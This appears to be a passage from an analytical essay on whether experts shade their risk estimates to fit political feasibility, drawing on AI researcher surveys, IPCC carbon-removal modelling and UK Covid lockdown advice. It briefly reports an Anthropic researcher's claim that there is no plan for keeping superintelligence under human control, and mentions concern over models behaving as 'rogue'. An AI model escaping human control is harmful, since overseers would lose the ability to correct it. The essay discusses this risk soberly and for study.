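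Fear can keep people from speaking publicly even when no rule forbids it. A researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind recalled a vague fear of speaking publicly that was stronger at OpenAI than at DeepMind. For a time he hardly cared whether he left OpenAI, but he was still afraid of angering people enough to be fired. Looking back, he often couldn't find anything concrete that had been worth fearing.

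The kind of pressure matters because each has a different remedy. If Congress became eager to regulate AI, an adviser who had feared dismissal could speak more freely. But the same change might make a company's review process stricter, because an alarming paper would be more likely to lead to a law. Comparing what people say before and after they leave a company would help isolate the employer's influence, as long as their views of the danger had not changed.

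The consequences of speaking bluntly also differ between companies. An Anthropic researcher in the 2025 discussion thought people at AI companies were less blunt than they should be, but said that expressing such views inside Anthropic had brought few negative consequences. The researcher also said that a moratorium of several decades would be a substantial improvement, even though they weren't campaigning for one that year because they judged that the political will was missing.

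A year later, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, went much further. He put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10% and said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). He was publicly supporting Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from the company and accused AI developers of gambling with people's lives. Working for an AI company therefore doesn't prevent everyone from stating a high figure.

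### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have compared the risk estimates that the same AI experts give in private and in public. The closest thing is an informal observation from a reader of the survey of 44 people working on long-term AI risk. The reader noticed that its results were higher than some other estimates and suggested that people may publish lower figures when their names are attached. Random noise and the influence of knowing who ran the survey were the reader's other possible explanations. Different people supplied the two sets of figures, so comparing them can't show that anyone stated a lower risk than they believed.

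The experiment proposed earlier, in which randomly chosen experts are asked to sign their estimates, would measure the effect of publicity but not how many experts have already understated the risk. Few would admit to it if asked directly. A list experiment, a standard method for asking embarrassing questions, could estimate the number. Half the experts would read four harmless statements, such as "I have testified to a legislature", and report only how many were true of them. The other half would get the same four plus "I have publicly given a lower risk estimate than I believed". If the first group averaged 1.8 true statements and the second 2.0, about 20% of the experts would have understated the risk.

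Nobody could tell which individuals had done so, so people should answer more honestly, but the method needs many participants. If answers in each group had a standard deviation of 1, reliably detecting a share of 20% would take nearly 800 experts. A survey of AI researchers could recruit that many, but a survey of policy advisers could not.

### The charge of exaggeration

Critics accuse AI experts of overstating the risk more often than understating it. Axios reported that many people saw Hubinger's post as either a public relations blunder or deliberate fear marketing, since Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares at a valuation of up to $2 trillion. Computing's *UK public gripped by fear over AI's impact on jobs* blames AI companies for "pushing doomerism" and names Altman and Amodei.

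Companies do have a motive to issue such warnings, which can make their products sound powerful. Transformer describes the usual pattern as a warning followed by reassurance that the company itself will build the safe version. Hubinger's post doesn't fit that pattern well because it left out the reassurance. Telling investors that the company has no plan for controlling its future products seems unlikely to help it sell shares.

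An expert exaggerates, in the strict sense, if she states a higher figure than she believes, and the evidence that experts do this is no better than the evidence that they understate. Hinton's private figure was higher than his public one. The anonymous researchers in the 2023 survey gave medians no higher than the bottom of his public range, but most of them had thought far less about the subject than he had. The list experiment could also test for exaggeration by giving a third group a statement about having published a higher estimate than they believed.

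Public debate can also overstate what experts think even when no expert exaggerates, because journalists quote the people with the most striking views. For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London asked AI researchers to name the one thing that most worried them about AI, and only 3% named existential risk. Misuse, malicious use and misinformation were each about three times as common. But this is better evidence of researchers' priorities than of the probabilities they assign, since a researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% might still worry most about misinformation, which she can already see.

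Surveys can be unrepresentative as well. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher who ignored her invitation to the 2023 survey, suggested to Scientific American that such surveys attract people who are keen to be heard. Many experts also think others exaggerate the risks. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that 43% agreed that catastrophic AI risks are overstated. Yet 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about such risks, so at least a fifth of respondents held both opinions.

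Sincere experts can also overestimate the danger. Transformer quotes a paper's concern that researchers who fear AI may be too quick to interpret a model's odd behaviour as "rogue". This bias affects what experts believe, and those who have it are not misleading anyone on purpose. The same is true of biases that make danger seem smaller.

### Disliked remedies and hopeless problems

Solution aversion is the best-known of these. *Solution Aversion* (Campbell and Kay, 2014) tested it in four studies with American participants. In one, Democrats and Republicans read a statement that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees during the century, together with a proposed remedy. Among Republicans, 22% believed that temperatures would rise at least that much when the remedy was government regulation, such as a tax on emissions, compared with 55% when it was free-market innovation in green technology.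 The remedy did not affect Democrats' belief.

Liberals reacted similarly to a remedy they disliked. In a study about violent home break-ins, supporters of gun control were more likely to play down how common the crime was when the proposed remedy was looser gun laws. People on both sides therefore seem to have judged the size of a problem partly by the remedy they would have to accept if it was real.

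In *Apocalypse Soon?*, Feinberg and Willer (2011) studied how people respond to problems that seem hopeless. They had 97 Berkeley students read an article on global warming that ended with either catastrophic consequences or possible solutions. Students who strongly believed that the world is just became more sceptical of global warming after the catastrophic ending and less sceptical after the hopeful one. In a second experiment, 45 volunteers watched a frightening video about climate change. Those who had first done a word puzzle that reminded them of the idea that the world is just came away more sceptical than the rest.

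These samples are small, and neither set of experiments appears to have had a large direct replication. Related work is mixed. Palm, Bolsen and Kingsland (2020) surveyed 1,915 Americans and found that urging people to change their own behaviour made them less convinced that climate change was speeding up, an effect similar to solution aversion. A 2024 experiment by Vlasceanu and colleagues tested 11 ways of communicating about climate change with more than 59,000 people in 63 countries. The gloomy message increased willingness to share climate information by about 12%, more than any other approach. Willingness to share information is not a measure of belief, but the result makes it hard to argue that alarming messages generally backfire.

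In the randomised test described earlier, the two effects would shift experts' views of the risk in opposite directions. News that a halt will pass could make researchers who dislike halts doubt the danger, while researchers who had stopped thinking about the danger because it seemed hopeless might take it more seriously. An average across many experts could hide both changes. Campbell and Kay tested remedies that people disliked, not ones that people thought would never be adopted.

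These findings may not apply to AI experts. The participants read one short text on a subject outside their work, and many could take their opinion from their political party. An AI researcher has spent years on her subject and may have a published estimate to defend. On the other hand, she has a salary, friends and perhaps company shares at stake, and she is better than most people at finding arguments for the answer she prefers.

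A study of the legal profession suggests that expertise keeps people's values from biasing their judgment only within their own field. Kahan and colleagues (2016), in *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?*, gave problems of legal interpretation to 253 judges, 217 lawyers and 800 members of the public. The public's answers followed their cultural and political values, but the judges' and lawyers' answers did not. On climate change and marijuana, however, the judges were divided along those lines. An AI researcher may likewise be impartial about whether a test shows that a model is deceptive, but less impartial about whether society will survive superintelligence, which nobody has practice in judging.

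### AI researchers who think AGI is inevitable

The UCL survey comes closest to showing whether AI researchers who think the technology can't be stopped also see it as less dangerous. In June and July 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues emailed 99,516 researchers who had recently published AI papers. They report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the questionnaire, but they analysed only 4,260 responses, about 4% of the people contacted. Of these respondents, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable, 24% disagreed and the rest did neither.

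Tech Brew's April 2025 article *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* reported that survey respondents who thought AGI was inevitable were more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible and to think its benefits outweighed its risks. Overall, 29% of respondents favoured the fastest possible development and 54% thought the benefits outweighed the risks.

The size of either association is less clear. O'Donovan and colleagues describe the link with fast development as statistically significant but give no percentages for it in their text. With groups this large, a difference of three or four percentage points would be statistically significant. The paper does give figures for several answers to the question about people's greatest worry.

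| Greatest worry about AI | Think AGI is inevitable | Do not think so |
|---|---|---|
| Existential risk or alignment | 5% | 1% |
| Privacy | 5% | 2% |
| Hype | 2% | 10% |

The association may arise because believing AGI is inevitable makes it seem less risky, as people come to accept what they can't prevent. In an experiment before the 2000 American presidential election, Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002) gave participants different forecasts of who would win. Both supporters and opponents rated a candidate more favourably when his victory seemed more likely, which offers some support for this explanation. But the UCL figures fit it poorly, since people who thought AGI inevitable were more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry.

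The causation could also be reversed, with optimism about AI leading a researcher to believe that AGI is inevitable. If she expects AI to cure diseases and make people rich, she may conclude that investors will never stop paying for it and that no government will dare to interfere. This would explain why she favours fast development, but not why others who believe AGI is inevitable worry more about extinction.

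A third factor could explain both answers, most likely a belief that AI will become extremely powerful. Someone who believes this will tend to expect AGI, large benefits and a greater danger of extinction, and will have little reason to complain about hype. That fits all the results except perhaps the one on privacy. Working for a company is a less likely explanation. Researchers in firms were more inclined to think the public worries too much about AI's risks, but they were also more likely than others to name hype as their greatest worry, while people who think AGI is inevitable were less likely to do so.

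The survey can't show whether experts state a lower risk than they believe, because respondents answered every question once and at the same time. It also left "inevitable" undefined. One respondent may have meant that nothing in physics or computer science rules AGI out, and another that no government will ever stop it, but only the second is a belief about political feasibility. A follow-up could ask respondents which they meant, show a random half of them evidence that governments have restrained other technologies, and then ask everyone how likely a catastrophe would be if governments passed no new AI laws. The evidence has no bearing on the risk without new laws, so if those who read it gave a higher figure than those who didn't, their earlier sense that nothing could be done had probably been lowering their estimates.

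## Climate and pandemic advice under political limits

Some climate and pandemic experts have said that what politicians or the public would accept affected the advice. Climate scientists have reported to governments through the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) since 1990, and a public inquiry has published the emails and witness statements of Britain's pandemic advisers. These records are much fuller than anything available on AI.

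### Carbon removal and the temperature targets

At the 2010 UN climate summit, governments set a limit of 2°C on global warming, and the Paris Agreement of 2015 added the aim of holding it to 1.5°C. Warming depends roughly on the total carbon dioxide people have emitted, so each limit implies a budget for future emissions. Every year of high emissions uses up part of that budget, so later cuts must be steeper.

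Modellers can avoid steep emissions cuts in their scenarios by assuming that people will later remove carbon dioxide from the air. Suppose the remaining carbon budget is 1,000 billion tonnes and the world emits 40 billion a year. If emissions start falling now in a straight line, they can take 50 years to reach zero. If governments wait 15 years, only 400 billion tonnes are left, and emissions then have to reach zero in 20 years. But if a modeller assumes that future generations will remove 500 billion tonnes, emissions can take 45 years to reach zero after the same delay, so waiting seems to make little difference to how fast they must fall, even though the limit is unchanged.

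The political scientist Oliver Geden thought climate advisers had used this method to tell politicians what they wanted to hear. Geden (2015) wrote in *Climate advisers must maintain integrity* that advisers felt they had to "be pragmatic or be ignored", and that many had chosen to be pragmatic. In 2007 the IPCC said emissions must peak by 2015 to keep warming within 2°C. Its next report, in 2014, described paths to the same limit in which emissions were higher in 2030 than in 2014. Advisers had once assumed that cutting emissions by more than 3% a year was not feasible, but these paths required cuts of 6% a year.

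They also needed carbon removal. Most models relied on growing plants, burning them for energy and burying the carbon dioxide. According to Geden, this would take 500 million hectares, one and a half times the area of India, and a capture technology that was still unproven. The assumed removal sometimes doubled the emissions budget. Policymakers were delighted to hear that 2°C was still within reach and ignored the assumptions behind it. Removal became just as important to the stricter 1.5°C target. In the IPCC's 2018 report, every path that met it with little or no overshoot removed between 100 billion and 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide during the century.

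Kevin Anderson, a climate scientist at the University of Manchester, made a similar charge that autumn in *Duality in climate science* (2015). He argued that politically palatable 2°C scenarios depended on speculative carbon removal or on "changing the past", meaning that emissions had to peak in a year that had already passed. According to the passage that Skeptical Science quotes, all 400 IPCC scenarios with at least an even chance of meeting the target relied on one of these assumptions, and many relied on both. FDSD, a foundation concerned with democracy and sustainable development, quotes his claim that the modelling community was "self-censoring". Anderson also feared the effect on policy, and says in the University of Manchester's *A reliance on negative emissions technologies is locking in carbon addiction* that these technologies appeal because they delay politically difficult policies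 and pass the problem to future generations.

Other scientists rejected these charges. The climatologist Stefan Rahmstorf said that Geden's claim disagreed with most scientific assessments and that Geden used provocative rhetoric to make up for a lack of arguments. A reader quoted this remark in a comment on *Geden in nature* (2015), a blog post by von Storch, a climate scientist who agreed with Geden. Geoengineering Monitor's *Responses to* (2016) reports that when Anderson and a colleague repeated the criticism in the journal Science, defenders of carbon removal compared using it to throwing a life preserver to someone who is drowning. They argued that the life preserver may not save the victim, but that this is no reason to keep it on the boat.

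Another defence is that the need for carbon removal was a finding. *Two degree climate target not possible without 'negative emissions', scientists warn* (Pidcock, 2015) reported on a study which concluded that every remaining option for staying below 2°C involved removal. Governments had asked how to meet the target, and by 2015 any honest answer had to include carbon removal. Ottmar Edenhofer, who co-chaired the IPCC group that assessed these scenarios, has compared its work to map-making, in which experts show the possible routes and politicians choose one. Geden himself praised the group for refusing to judge whether 2°C or 1.5°C was the right target, because that choice depends on values.

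How the models work can also explain much of the delay in cutting emissions. They calculate the cheapest way to meet a target over a century, giving less weight to later costs. At a discount rate of 5% a year, removing a tonne of carbon dioxide for $100 in 50 years counts as a cost of about $9 today. Even a modeller who never thought about politics would therefore get scenarios that leave a lot of the work to the future. The change from 3% to 6% is harder to explain this way. It suggests that some advisers revised their view of what was feasible because the target would otherwise have been out of reach, although better modelling could also have changed their view.

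If Geden and Anderson are right, the modellers kept the target and made it look easier to reach by replacing a political problem (rapid cuts in emissions) with a technical one (carbon removal on an enormous scale). This differs from trimming, in which an adviser would have recommended a weaker target, such as 3°C. In the formula V = p × B, the change raised p, the chance that the policy would be adopted, but made B, its benefit, depend on a technology that might never work at that scale. Geden (2015) wrote that advice should ideally be both scientifically sound and politically viable, and that the two standards can conflict. A minister who reads only that 2°C remains achievable can't tell which standard the adviser gave up.

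In two surveys, most climate scientists who replied expected the world to miss the targets. In 2021, the journal Nature sent an anonymous survey to 233 IPCC authors, and six in ten of the 92 who replied expected at least 3°C of warming by 2100. When The Guardian surveyed IPCC authors and editors in 2024, 77% of the 380 who replied expected at least 2.5°C, and only 6% thought the world would stay within 1.5°C.

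These answers are consistent with the scenarios. A scenario describes what would happen if governments followed a certain path, while the survey answers estimate what will happen, allowing for the likelihood that governments won't follow it. A scientist can sincerely say that 2°C is achievable and that she expects 3°C. The Guardian quoted many of its respondents by name, so they weren't hiding their expectations. But the official reports were mainly about what was achievable, and the scientists' own forecasts reached the public through journalists.

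### Erring on the side of least drama

Geden and Anderson accused climate experts of making the solution look too easy. In *Climate change prediction* (2013), Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues suggest that the same community has tended to make the problem look too small. They call this "erring on the side of least drama". They reviewed studies that compared IPCC predictions with what happened, including the following.

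| Subject | IPCC prediction | Later observations or research |
|---|---|---|
| Sea level | Less than 2 mm of rise a year (2001 report) | 3.3 mm a year from 1993 to 2006 |
| Temperature | A range of possible warming (2001 report) | 0.33°C in the 16 years after 1990, in the upper part of the range |
| Temperature | An earlier forecast (1990 report) | Less warming than predicted |
| Arctic summer sea ice | Gradual decline (models in the 2007 report) | Much faster retreat, with record lows in 2007 and 2012 |
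| Hurricanes | More intense storms likely (2007 report) | A review by ten experts broadly agreed |

The IPCC had also left out the greenhouse gases that melting permafrost could release, although permafrost contains more than twice as much carbon as the atmosphere. Brysse and colleagues conclude that the errors since the first IPCC report have mostly been underestimates. They acknowledge that these examples are only a few of the many predictions climate scientists have made.

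One of their examples shows what can happen to scientists who warn of a danger. In January 1992, NASA researchers found high levels of ozone-destroying chlorine over the Arctic, and in February they warned that an ozone hole might open there that spring. The rest of the winter was unusually warm, and no hole appeared. The Washington Times accused the agency of raising a false alarm to promote an environmental agenda. A NASA spokesman said the agency would not issue another press release "until we have a complete story to tell". The underlying science was sound, and a severe ozone hole did open over the Arctic in 2011.

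Jonathan Shanklin, who helped discover the Antarctic ozone hole, gave the paper its closest thing to evidence of strategic understatement. He told the researchers in 2009 that scientists' best guesses for many climate scenarios "were actually worse than those in the report". Brysse and colleagues take him to mean that the scientists were protecting their credibility. Neil Harris, who contributed to two IPCC reports, agreed that they had underemphasised the more extreme possibilities. He thought one reason was the treatment of Ben Santer, a lead author whom industry vilified after the 1995 report blamed people for global warming. However, Shanklin was describing other people's beliefs, and neither man gave figures to compare with the published ones.

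The most consequential case is the treatment of ice sheets in the IPCC's 2007 report, which predicted between 0.18 and 0.59 metres of sea level rise by 2100. Satellites had shown parts of West Antarctica changing much faster than the models could explain, so the models were plainly unreliable. The IPCC considered using rougher methods or presenting its range as a probable minimum, but instead assumed that the ice would keep flowing into the sea at about the same rate. Soon afterwards, individual scientists published estimates as high as two metres.

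Brysse and colleagues think scientists' reluctance to make dramatic claims comes mainly from the norms of science rather than from politics. Scientists prize restraint and require more evidence for a dramatic claim than for a dull one, so fear of critics reinforces a caution they already have. American scientists faced the most hostile critics, but the IPCC is international and the pattern is older than the worst attacks. The same reluctance appeared in the debate over whether a meteorite had killed the dinosaurs, which had no policy at stake. One palaeontologist wrote that his colleagues preferred whichever explanation satisfied "the principle of minimum astonishment". This caution may be stronger in committees, which have to agree on a text.

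RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists, was unconvinced and argued that the examples show a preference for quantitative over qualitative reasoning. That preference explains the ice sheet case at least as well, since the authors included what they could calculate and left out what they couldn't. The published risk may be too low under either explanation, but if RealClimate is right, getting a higher number would have required better models rather than a friendlier government.

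### British advice before the first lockdown

Feasibility has a clearer role in the British response to Covid-19. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, and Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer for England, led the scientific advice to ministers, drawing on the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) and its modelling subgroup. Hallett (2025), in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, the second volume of the inquiry's report on political decisions, quotes the prime minister, Boris Johnson, praising both men for presenting the science in the way "most useful to political decision-makers".

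Neil Ferguson, an epidemiologist at Imperial College London, sat on both groups. In *Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson* (2023), he distinguishes two strategies. Suppression means restricting contact so much that each infected person infects fewer than one other on average, and the epidemic shrinks. Mitigation only slows the spread, so the epidemic has a lower peak and then ends as people become immune.

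Before 2020, planners had considered only mitigation. They wanted society to function as normally as possible, so they studied measures they thought feasible, such as isolating the sick, quarantining their households and closing schools for a limited time. Ferguson cannot recall any meeting with British or American policymakers about suppressing a pandemic for many months. Early discussions at SAGE were similar, and in the first half of February the modellers' papers covered school and university closures, limits on mass gatherings, and masks as ways to delay the peak.

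On 25 February Ferguson's team showed SAGE the effects of four measures, each lasting six months:

- closing schools and universities
- isolating people with symptoms for seven days
- isolating the rest of their household for 14 days
- cutting contacts by 75% outside home, school and work, and by 25% at work

Strong combinations of measures might stop the epidemic from growing, but it would return once people resumed normal life. Whitty immediately responded that a second peak in autumn or winter could be worse, because the health service would already be under pressure from other infections. For the next two weeks, SAGE therefore asked for modelling of milder measures that would flatten the first peak without causing a second.

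#### Italy's example

China locked down Wuhan on 23 January. In the newspaper interview *People don't agree with lockdown and try to undermine the scientists* (Whipple, 2020), Ferguson said that he and his colleagues had assumed no European government could get away with a lockdown like that, until Italy imposed one. Few experts have said so clearly that a foreign example corrected their belief about political feasibility.

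In his witness statement, however, Ferguson writes that he became convinced such measures could be implemented in Britain when the Italian authorities ordered people in part of Lombardy to stay at home in late February. He still did not strongly advise suppression until 13 March, more than two weeks later, so other doubts must have held him back.

| Ferguson's doubt about suppression | What changed |
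|---|---|
| Would it stop the virus? | Chinese case numbers persuaded him by the third week of February |
| Could a European government impose it? | Northern Italy persuaded him in late February |
| Could a country keep it up until there was a vaccine? | Nothing settled this, and he was still uncertain on 16 March |
| Should a scientist recommend it? | He proposed it in print on 16 March, when he thought the government had already decided |

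Political feasibility covers the second and third doubts, because a policy has to be adopted and then kept in place. Italy's example could quickly show that a democracy would adopt a lockdown, but not that people would accept one for a year. On 21 February, Ferguson warned Whitty and Vallance that without a strategy, Britain risked being "bounced" into copying Italy, which he then thought unsustainable and very costly. On 10 March, he told an official in Downing Street that massive social distancing "could be worse than the disease", and that nobody knew whether a country could sustain it for long enough. Whitty warned publicly that month that people might tire of restrictions that began too early.

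The counterfactual test gives a mixed result for Ferguson. If someone had guaranteed in early March that ministers would order a lockdown and the public would obey it until a vaccine arrived, one of his reasons for holding back would have disappeared. He would still have worried about the economic and social harm. He would also have believed that scientists should describe the effects of policies and leave the choice to politicians, since scientists have no more democratic right to decide than anyone else.

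Steven Riley, a colleague in Ferguson's research centre, took a different view of that role. He argued openly for suppression in a paper that the modellers discussed on 11 March. He predicted that frightened people would change their behaviour anyway, and that mitigation would last up to 18 months and lead to between 400,000 and 1.7 million deaths. Ferguson thought the historical record did not support the prediction of such a long epidemic. The two had much the same information, so they seem to have disagreed more about modelling and the duties of scientists than about what the public would accept.

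At a tense SAGE meeting on 13 March, Ferguson asked the health service's representatives whether hospitals could cope under any of the mitigation plans. They said no, the first time he had heard them say so on the record. Two days later, ministers saw a comparison of mitigation and suppression. On 16 March the government advised people to avoid unnecessary contact, and Ferguson's team published Report 9, which called suppression "the only viable strategy at the current time". He accepts that this was a policy proposal but felt the government had in effect made the decision the day before. The lockdown followed on 23 March.

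Beliefs about feasibility may have mattered most before any of these meetings. Planners had assumed for years that only limited restrictions were realistic, so nobody had worked out how to run a long lockdown, what it would cost or how to end it. The advisers then had a few days to answer those questions.

#### Other causes of the delay

Ferguson's first estimate of how deadly the virus was, which appeared on 10 February, implied that about 1% of infected people in Britain would die, or roughly 500,000 people if the virus spread unchecked. SAGE did not adopt the figure for planning until the end of the month, and final approval did not come until March. Some members doubted the estimate and did not want to rely on one team. In a further statement published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), Ferguson says that the demand for comparable results from several independent groups delayed important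 findings. Brysse and colleagues describe the same caution in the IPCC, over years rather than weeks.

Officials also called the 1% figure part of a "reasonable worst case", although Ferguson considered it the most likely value. He thinks the label may have led people in government to expect something milder. He voiced his concerns only in "measured terms" until the week of 9 March. People who heard him before then could have underestimated his alarm, but he was not strategically understating the risk, because he did not give them a figure lower than the one he believed.

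The advisers also did not know how far the virus had spread. Until March, British laboratories mostly tested people who had travelled to places with known outbreaks, so they missed infections caught in Britain. Pym's *England chief medical officer 'wrong' for not abandoning containment* reports the inquiry's finding that this lack of knowledge was why scientists did not advise a change of policy by 12 March. The inquiry also found that Whitty did not want Britain to be the first country to give up on containing the virus. He was judging how the decision would look beside other governments' policies, which had the opposite effect to Italy's example.

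Small delays mattered because infections were doubling about every four days. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025) summarises the official verdict as "too little, too late". It cites modelling in which a lockdown a week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England by July. Health officials had given misleading assurances that the country was well prepared, and none of the four governments paid enough attention to a possible second wave. In February, the scientists had worried about a second wave, but mainly as a reason not to suppress the first.

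In the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report*, its chair, Heather Hallett, says that governments should avoid national lockdowns if they can, and that they can do so only by acting early. If the restrictions of 16 March had come sooner, the lockdown might have been shorter or unnecessary. An adviser who rejected moderate restrictions in February as more than the public would accept may therefore have made harsher ones more likely in March.

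A columnist for UnHerd (2025) called the finding predetermined and complained that the inquiry had ignored peer-reviewed studies of how lockdowns affected mortality. Ferguson agrees with the inquiry about timing. In *Neil Ferguson*, an interview with Times Higher Education, he called the delay Britain's "biggest mistake" of the pandemic. But his statement dates from 2023 and the Italian remark from late 2020, both after the outcome of the first wave was known. The emails he wrote at the time are better evidence. They support the account in his statement, in which doubts about cost and endurance remained after Italy had removed the other doubt.

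### The American decision to shorten isolation

On 27 December 2021, as the Omicron variant spread, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) cut the recommended isolation period for infected people without symptoms from ten days to five, followed by five days of wearing a mask around others. The agency attributed the change to evidence that most transmission happens in the day or two before symptoms begin and the two or three days after. Two days later its director, Rochelle Walensky, told CNN that the change also had a lot to do with what the agency "thought people would be able to tolerate". She said fewer than a third of people who should isolate were doing so.

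Her reasoning can be sound, because a health agency's advice works only if people follow it. Suppose ten days of isolation prevent all the transmission that isolating can prevent, and five days prevent 80% of it. If 30% of infected people would follow the ten-day rule, the five-day rule prevents as much transmission if 37.5% follow it. Ferguson had reasoned the same way in March 2020, when Whitty asked him whether people with symptoms should isolate for 7 or 14 days. He thought the extra week would prevent little transmission and might lead fewer people to comply.

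This differs from the political feasibility of a law. The CDC could issue either rule without anyone's consent, so the chance of adoption was 100% for both. The benefit, B, depended on what people would tolerate, and an adviser who ignored this would have misjudged which rule was better. But an adviser who favored the shorter rule for this reason would need evidence that more people would follow it, not just that few followed the longer one.

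The agency may also have had other motives. Employers were short of staff, and Delta Air Lines had asked the week before for a five-day isolation period for vaccinated workers. Critics also objected that the CDC did not require a negative test, although some people are still infectious after five days. Readers of the announcement could not tell how much of the decision rested on virology and how much on a guess about behaviour. Walensky deserves credit for saying that the guess played a part, but the agency should have said so in the announcement.

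### Which features carry over to AI

Governments had agreed to a 2°C target, which pushed climate modellers to find assumptions that kept it within reach. No treaty sets an acceptable level of risk from AI, so an AI expert who expects governments to refuse strong measures is more likely to recommend weaker ones than to adjust assumptions to fit a target.

No body of AI experts has the IPCC's standing. The closest equivalent is the International AI Safety Report, led by Yoshua Bengio, which summarises the science without recommending policies. Most AI advice comes from individuals, companies and campaign groups, who don't have to agree on a text. That should make their advice less cautious than a committee's, but it also means nobody is responsible for giving governments the full range of options.

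The British advisers learned within weeks that they had misjudged the epidemic, because hospitals were filling up. People who advise on AI may not learn of a mistake until it is too late to act. Incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face's systems give some warning, but experts disagree about what they imply for more capable models, whereas nobody could dispute the number of patients in intensive care. In this respect AI is more like climate change than a pandemic, though AI capabilities are changing far faster than the climate.

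A foreign example could still change beliefs about what is possible. If China halted large training runs, American advisers could no longer say that no major government would do so. But a halt by one country would be less persuasive than Italy's lockdown, which protected Italians whether or not Britain copied it. A country that halts AI training alone remains exposed to systems that others build, and may also fear losing its lead. The most persuasive example for AI would therefore be an agreement that two rivals had kept for a year or more, which is much harder to achieve than a lockdown.

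Assumptions like carbon removal are perhaps the easiest thing for AI advisers to copy by accident. An expert might call rapid AI development acceptable because she assumes that researchers, or AI systems themselves, will solve alignment in time. She may be right, just as carbon removal may eventually work. But if she adopted that assumption because she thought governments would never agree to slow down, her audience should know. She could state the risk both with and without the hoped-for solution. Geden complained that ministers had to look in the fine print for the answer without carbon removal.
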